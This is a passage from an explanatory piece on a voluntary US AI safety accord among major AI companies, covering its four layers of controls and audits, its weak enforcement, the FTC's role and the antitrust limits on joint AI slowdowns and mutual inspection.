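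1. Internal controls to monitor what its models can do, particularly in hacking and in biological and chemical threats, and to keep them from breaking into other systems.
2. An internal team to make sure that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator to assess the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board to oversee all of this and receive the reports.

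The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. They accepted that it may eventually make sense to turn the four layers into law.

The accord creates no new legal duties, and Trump called it "morally binding", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. It contains no sanctions. It also doesn't set up a common auditor or a standard way of testing, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Each company can choose its own auditor and agree its own tests, so clean reports from two companies may mean quite different things.

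The agreement also contains very little peer monitoring. Under its text, "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", and the auditors report to each company's own board. In terms of the two-company game, there is no fine to remove the temptation to cheat, and a signatory gets no reliable information about whether its rivals are keeping their word. The companies could get that information at their regular meetings if they agreed to show one another their audits.

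None of the four layers mentions the theft of model weights, so an auditor who checks only what the accord lists could give a company a perfect report without checking who has access to its weights.

Critics thought the agreement was too weak. Sarah Myers West, a former adviser to the FTC, told the Associated Press that the voluntary commitments under President Biden had at least included specific guidelines for tests and transparency reports. In the same article, which the Los Angeles Times published as *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump’s calls*, David Robinson, who had recently left OpenAI's safety team, called the accord "no substitute for hard law". The Cato Institute was more favourable, arguing that audits could find flaws before anyone got hurt and that companies could adapt the controls as the technology changed. But it also asked who would decide whether controls were "robust",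 and what would happen when a new company that hadn't signed became important.

The FTC might help enforce the accord. Federal law forbids companies to deceive consumers, and a company that publicly promises an audit and doesn't have one may be breaking that law. A law firm's article, *Those AI commitments from the tech companies aren't just voluntary*, makes this argument about AI pledges and cites the $22.5 million Google paid in 2012 over its privacy assurances to users of Apple's browser. Google paid that much because it had broken an earlier settlement with the FTC. A company's first deception usually leads to an order to change its conduct, with fines only if it breaks the order.

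Vague promises would be the hardest to enforce, as with California's SB 53. The FTC could easily establish whether a company had appointed an auditor and a board committee, but it would have much more trouble proving that the company's internal controls weren't "robust." The commission also may not be eager to try, because its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, sits on a presidential task force meant to keep the United States dominant in AI.

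### What antitrust law allows

Agreements between competitors can be illegal even when they are meant to protect people. Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts treat some of these, such as price-fixing and agreements to limit output, as illegal *per se*, so companies can't defend them by pointing to their benefits. Courts judge most others by the *rule of reason*, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

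An agreement to pause AI development looks like an agreement to limit output. Felstead examined four versions of a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which developers pause when a model fails a test for dangerous abilities:

| Version | How the pause comes about | Felstead's view of the legal risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Each company decides alone, under public pressure | Little, because there is no agreement |
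| Pausing agreement | The companies sign a contract to pause when any of them finds a dangerous model | Considerable; a court might find it illegal per se |
| Mutual auditor | Each company signs with the same auditor and pauses if its own or a rival's model fails | Uncertain, though independent and objective tests would help |
| Legal requirement | A law tells them to pause | None |

Safety is a weak defence in American antitrust law. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had barred its members from competing on price. The society argued that cheap bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The court said, in effect, that Congress had decided in favour of competition, and that engineers couldn't exempt themselves on the grounds that competition was harmful.

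AI companies soon met the same problem. In his September essay, Amodei wrote that the government would need to issue a "narrow waiver" for certain safety conversations between companies. Altman answered that OpenAI saw no need to wait for one. On 18 September, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, alleging an illegal agreement to slow down. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that the plaintiffs built their case almost entirely from public statements. They treat Amodei's request for a waiver as a sign that the companies knew the legal risk, and Altman's refusal to wait as a sign of intent, but they don't claim that the safety concerns are fake.

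The lawsuit may fail, since chief executives who praise one another's essays haven't necessarily agreed on anything. It could still make them more cautious about what they say to each other. It also discourages useful candour, because a company that openly asks whether cooperation is legal gives its opponents evidence they wouldn't have if it had kept quiet.

The government has shown little sympathy for a waiver. Ferguson said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for both regulation and an antitrust exemption, because the combination could protect them from new competitors, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that by October the administration was calling the request "moat-digging". The suspicion is reasonable, because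 a few large companies that agree on how fast to move are also agreeing on how hard to compete, and smaller developers would have no say.

Most of the antitrust experts consulted for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption too, but many wanted official guidance. The two federal antitrust agencies published general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in 2000, then withdrew them without a replacement in the last weeks of the Biden administration. In 2026 they opened an inquiry into new guidelines, and the Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026) and others submitted comments. Meanwhile, a company can ask the Justice Department whether it would object to a specific plan, as several of the experts recommended.

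These limits matter much more for a joint slowdown than for security upkeep. Closing old accounts, for example, doesn't reduce anyone's output or raise prices. Felstead thinks that companies can probably test each other's models and share incident reports without raising serious antitrust concerns. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act, a federal law on joint research, already requires courts to judge many such projects by the rule of reason. The antitrust agencies have also said in the past that companies may share cybersecurity information.

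The main legal danger in mutual inspection is that inspectors might learn a competitor's plans. An engineer from a rival who reads a company's access lists could work out which projects are growing and when a model is due for release. The companies could avoid this by jointly hiring a single independent inspector who passes on only a grade. Each quarter, the inspector would check a random sample of accounts at every company. The chief executives would see all the grades side by side, as the heads of nuclear utilities do.
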